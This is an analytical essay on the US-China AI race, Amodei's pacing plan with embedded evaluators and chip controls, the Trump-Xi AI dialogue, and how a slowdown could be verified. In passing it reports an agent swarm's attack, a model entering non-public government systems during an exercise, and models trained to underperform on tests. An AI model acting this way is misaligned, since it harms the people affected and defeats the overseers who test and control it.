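The international race has had its clearest effect on politics. American politicians used China to argue for overriding state laws, and Beijing may have had foreign competition in mind when it relaxed its 2023 draft. Among developers, the race's most likely effect is the Chinese preference for open weights, which American chip controls encouraged. Releasing a model openly isn't necessarily careless, but the developer can't add missing safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. There is no well-documented case of a developer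 in either country skipping a particular safety test because of the other country.

Commercial haste is easier to document. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed some of its most important tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the schedule had been stressful for staff. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took more than a month to publish a safety report. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testers finished examining an OpenAI model only after the company's staff had begun using it widely. Competition from American companies and ordinary launch deadlines explain these cases better than competition from China does.

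Competition has sometimes raised standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's in 2023, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later required such documents from some developers. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better than its own and costs about the same. Tencent's safety report could put similar pressure on other Chinese companies.

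Customers reward only part of this work. A Chinese developer hoping to sell agents to foreign banks has a good reason to fix the weakness CAISI found. Preparing to control much more powerful AI brings in little business, and no company in the index got better than a D+ for it.

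## Leadership as balancing speed with safety

Customers pay little for research on controlling AI much more powerful than today's, so developers who want time for it usually have to slow down somewhat. People who tie leadership to safety think the leading country should accept the delay. They reach this view in three ways.

Some regard a lead as time to spend on safety. A country six months ahead can spend up to six months on precautions and still finish first. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use a lead this way. On this view, a longer lead is always better, and slowing the rival is one way to get it.

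Others want the leader to set standards that competitors copy, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". If this works, a rival that catches up will already have adopted the leader's safeguards, so a shrinking lead is less worrying.

Others argue that no country wins if it loses control of its AI, because a system that escaped its developers could harm both countries. On this view, each government has a reason to care about the other's precautions, and even to help with them.

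The three arguments imply different policies toward China: holding it back, setting it a good example, or helping it. Amodei uses all three in his two essays on pacing, which makes the essays the fullest case for this kind of leadership. Using all three is also why Chinese critics accuse him of wanting opposite things.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei wrote the September essay because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the summer's attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He treats the attack as a warning to every developer, since others, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder incidents.

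Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act on their own or deceive anyone much. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

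The same reasoning could justify waiting again, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Amodei answers that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within six to 12 months, so waiting for better models to study has become too dangerous.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
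2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also outlines a US law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of AI research so that it never becomes fully self-improving, and set a pace for the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as unachievable and undesirable,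 partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The November essay also explains how the race to the top is supposed to work. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

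The pressure has had mixed results in the United States, where competitors copied Anthropic's safety framework in 2023 but several have since weakened their promises to pause. It is probably weak in China, because few engineers choose between a job at Anthropic and one at DeepSeek, and Anthropic bans Chinese customers, so neither engineers nor customers can pass it on. Chinese developers can still read what American ones publish, and the Shanghai framework of 2025 resembles American frameworks closely enough to suggest that some do.

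### Six weeks and two or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company is using the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

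The six-week delay will do little to slow AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks and less than 1 percent of the extra year that Amodei hopes for. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't slowed down.

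Amodei presents the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards the law he wants, so their value depends mostly on whether others follow, and it is too early to tell if they will. The delay also gives Anthropic six weeks to work on its own model, even if it hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous one.

Legislators may learn more about speed limits from another of Anthropic's experiments. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The wait adds at most 12 percent to the development cycle if a new generation of models takes four months, and up to 47 percent if it takes one month. The actual delay is smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model, but a fixed wait is useful because it slows AI research most when that research is moving fastest.

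### Why he wants the chip controls to stay

The September essay urged the US government to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The November rule on remote access has since put part of this into effect. Amodei's latest version of the third step is to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

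The case for doing both rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose American developers would reach some critical ability in 18 months at full speed, and Chinese developers six months later. The Americans could then delay by up to six months without being overtaken. To delay by a year, they would need Chinese progress to be a fifth slower, so that China arrives no earlier than month 30. To delay by two years, they would need it to be about 43 percent slower. The American lead of roughly half a year is therefore too short for what Amodei wants to do with it, unless China slows down by agreement or because it lacks chips.

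This calculation wrongly treats the two countries' progress as independent. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. Pacing would therefore slow China somewhat, even without the chip controls. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody knows.

Denial supports pacing as long as the United States acts alone, because chip controls protect the lead that pacing uses up, but the two conflict when Washington asks Beijing to slow down too. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay behind, and the controls would push it further back. Beijing would give up its chance to catch up in return for a lower risk of disaster. A government that greatly feared losing control of AI might accept that, but one that mainly feared American dominance would want more.

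Washington could use denial as a bargaining tool by offering to relax its chip controls in exchange for limits it could verify. Amodei insists on keeping the controls, which seems to rule this out. The US government has so far kept the subjects separate, leaving chip controls out of September's talks on AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks succeeded anyway, so denial doesn't prevent every agreement. But China might lose the race if it accepted a speed limit, while it gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an incident channel.

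### Objections from Beijing and at home

China's commerce ministry answered the September essay within days, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Global Times, which carried the remarks, also quoted three Chinese researchers who said the proposal combined cooperation with containment. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits he would eventually need China's help but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models, and to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

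Stan observes that the ministry treated a company executive's blog post as White House policy. The researchers still describe the plan accurately, since Amodei openly wants both things. Their criticism gives China a reason to distrust the offer, but it doesn't show that AI is developing at a safe speed. Chinese developers would need time to make their models safe even if every American motive were bad.

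Liu Shaoshan, who works on robots in Shenzhen, argued that once people say AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and is no longer an ordinary business. A Chinese official who believes this will find it hard to see Anthropic's safety advice as separate from American strategy.

American opponents of pacing argue that it would help China. Sedensky reports in *Bessent* (2026) that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that it would let China catch up. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the AI race: owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. Open models can't satisfy a rule that someone must be able to withdraw them. China already leads in open models, and Alibaba's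 Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months.

The worry about open models is reasonable if a law requires every powerful model to be recallable. It is a weak objection to embedded evaluators, who can examine an open model before release just as they would a closed one. Most of the top American models are closed, so slowing them would barely reduce the United States' present share of open ones. The argument about superintelligence is stronger, but it applies to an American slowdown that China ignores. Amodei shares that worry, which is why he wants the chip controls.

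In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to who is proposing the limits. He grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and would want the rest of the industry to adopt its testing practices. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that voluntary monitoring would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

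Pay is one reason to expect this. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors, but if they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and notes that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

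A law could solve part of this problem by guaranteeing evaluators access and paying them from public money or an industry levy. Amodei's September essay asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and he included the requirement in the law he proposed in November. He adds that a White House accord with the industry recommends similar steps. But the accord is voluntary, so the companies decide how much their evaluators see until Congress acts.

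### What China means by balance

In its 2023 rules on generative AI, the Chinese government promises equal emphasis on development and security. Xi usually adds that AI must remain under human control. According to China's account of his September talks with Trump, AI should be "always under human control" and the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

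The formula is broader in Chinese than in English because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to an AI system that escapes its operators, a cyberattack or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. China's binding rules deal mostly with political and social harms, while its guidance on loss of control is voluntary.

The formula is also more precise about development than about safety. AI Plus sets dates and percentages for development, but no comparable target limits how powerful a Chinese model may become or how quickly. The formula commits China to supervising AI and discussing its dangers with other countries, but not to slowing development.

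Taken literally, human control could rule out full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's proposed law would also restrict. That overlap makes recursive self-improvement a promising subject for an agreement, though neither government has proposed one. But Beijing could also say that people remain in control as long as an official can switch the system off.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This is a good argument for talking, but it will not encourage Chinese officials to speak freely.

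On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later called the AI talks in that round of trade negotiations a "first dialogue". They were the first under that trade process, but officials from both countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

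Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis*, which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) published that day, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its account of what the leaders had agreed late that night, and the Chinese government followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in small ways:

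| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House wrote that both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text kept "AI". The difference may be harmless, since American law gives the two terms the same meaning, but it could cause trouble later if one side took "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful systems.

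Neither text limits what either country may build, and neither mentions chips or inspections. The governments also haven't explained who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

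An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold. One of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have seen an American cyberattack, and a quick explanation could have been valuable. But if Washington had to report every such incident, it would regularly tell its main rival about the faults of American models.

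Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November, saying the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after Washington announced its rule on remote access. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but didn't define it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the regional summit there the same day, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate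 on safety. The two statements are compatible, because a government can oppose worldwide regulation and still make a deal with one rival.

Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said the agreement covered "major" military actions, which is much narrower. Under the narrower version, a person might only have to approve the start of a campaign, and software could then choose every target.

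Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*), and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Biden and Xi's promise in November 2024 was narrower, covering only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House published it.

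There appears to be no report of the new dialogue meeting by early December. The September session took place before the leaders formally created the dialogue, and on 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date for the next exchange. Officials may have met privately, or may count the conversation in Shenzhen as a meeting of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

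Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His position on China is close to Amodei's in combining talks and chip restrictions with staying ahead, but it does not include Amodei's slowdown. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan write that neither country is ready to slow down, though the two have plenty to discuss.

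### How anyone could check a slowdown

A government that agreed to slow down would want proof that its rival was doing the same. Inspectors would need something to measure, a way to observe it, and enough warning to respond before a country that cheated gained much of an advantage.

A model's ability is hard to measure, because a developer can keep its best model secret or train it to do badly on tests. Computing power is easier to measure, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have drawn about three megawatts, which is easy to hide in an industrial district. A training run 100 times as large, on similar chips and over the same two months, would draw nearly 290 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the building and cooling system needed for that, and the power company would know how much electricity the site was using.

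Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses of the same chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. Chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and developers would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors could then check the log by repeating small parts of the run, without taking a copy of the model. This requires chips that the developer can't tamper with and an agreed list of where all the chips are.

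A cap on computing power would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer under a fixed cap could still train models each year that would have needed three times as much computing the year before. To hold ability steady, the two governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year. They would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving, and each would have reason to misstate the rate.

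Limits on recursive self-improvement are even harder to check from outside. A data centre looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or running thousands of automated researchers. Only someone inside the company could tell whether it had waited 14 days before using its new model for research. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down.

Rivals have accepted resident inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned medium-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Magna, Utah. Both teams stayed until 2001. They mainly watched the factory gates and measured what came out, so they needed to learn few manufacturing secrets. Inspectors could not track AI models by watching the exits, because a model can be sent out of a building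 over a cable. An inspector who saw enough to judge a laboratory's pace would probably also learn its methods.

Each country could instead use its own evaluators and exchange their findings, but then each would have to trust evaluators who answer to the other government. Smaller exchanges might build some of that trust. Kyle Chan suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

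The time it takes to catch a cheat matters as much as the chance of catching one. If one country secretly returned to full speed while the other kept to half speed, it would gain six months on the other in a year, about as much as the present American lead. If inspectors found out within two months, the gain would be at most one month.

Chip export licences create records of who bought which chips and where they went, which inspectors could use, but the controls also encourage Chinese owners to hide what they have. If restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have entered China, they could support about five of the large training runs described above, and no list covers them. Washington could offer to overlook how China obtained those chips if Beijing declared them. That would make a count possible, but it would also reward years of smuggling, and an American government committed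 to maintaining export controls would find it hard to offer.
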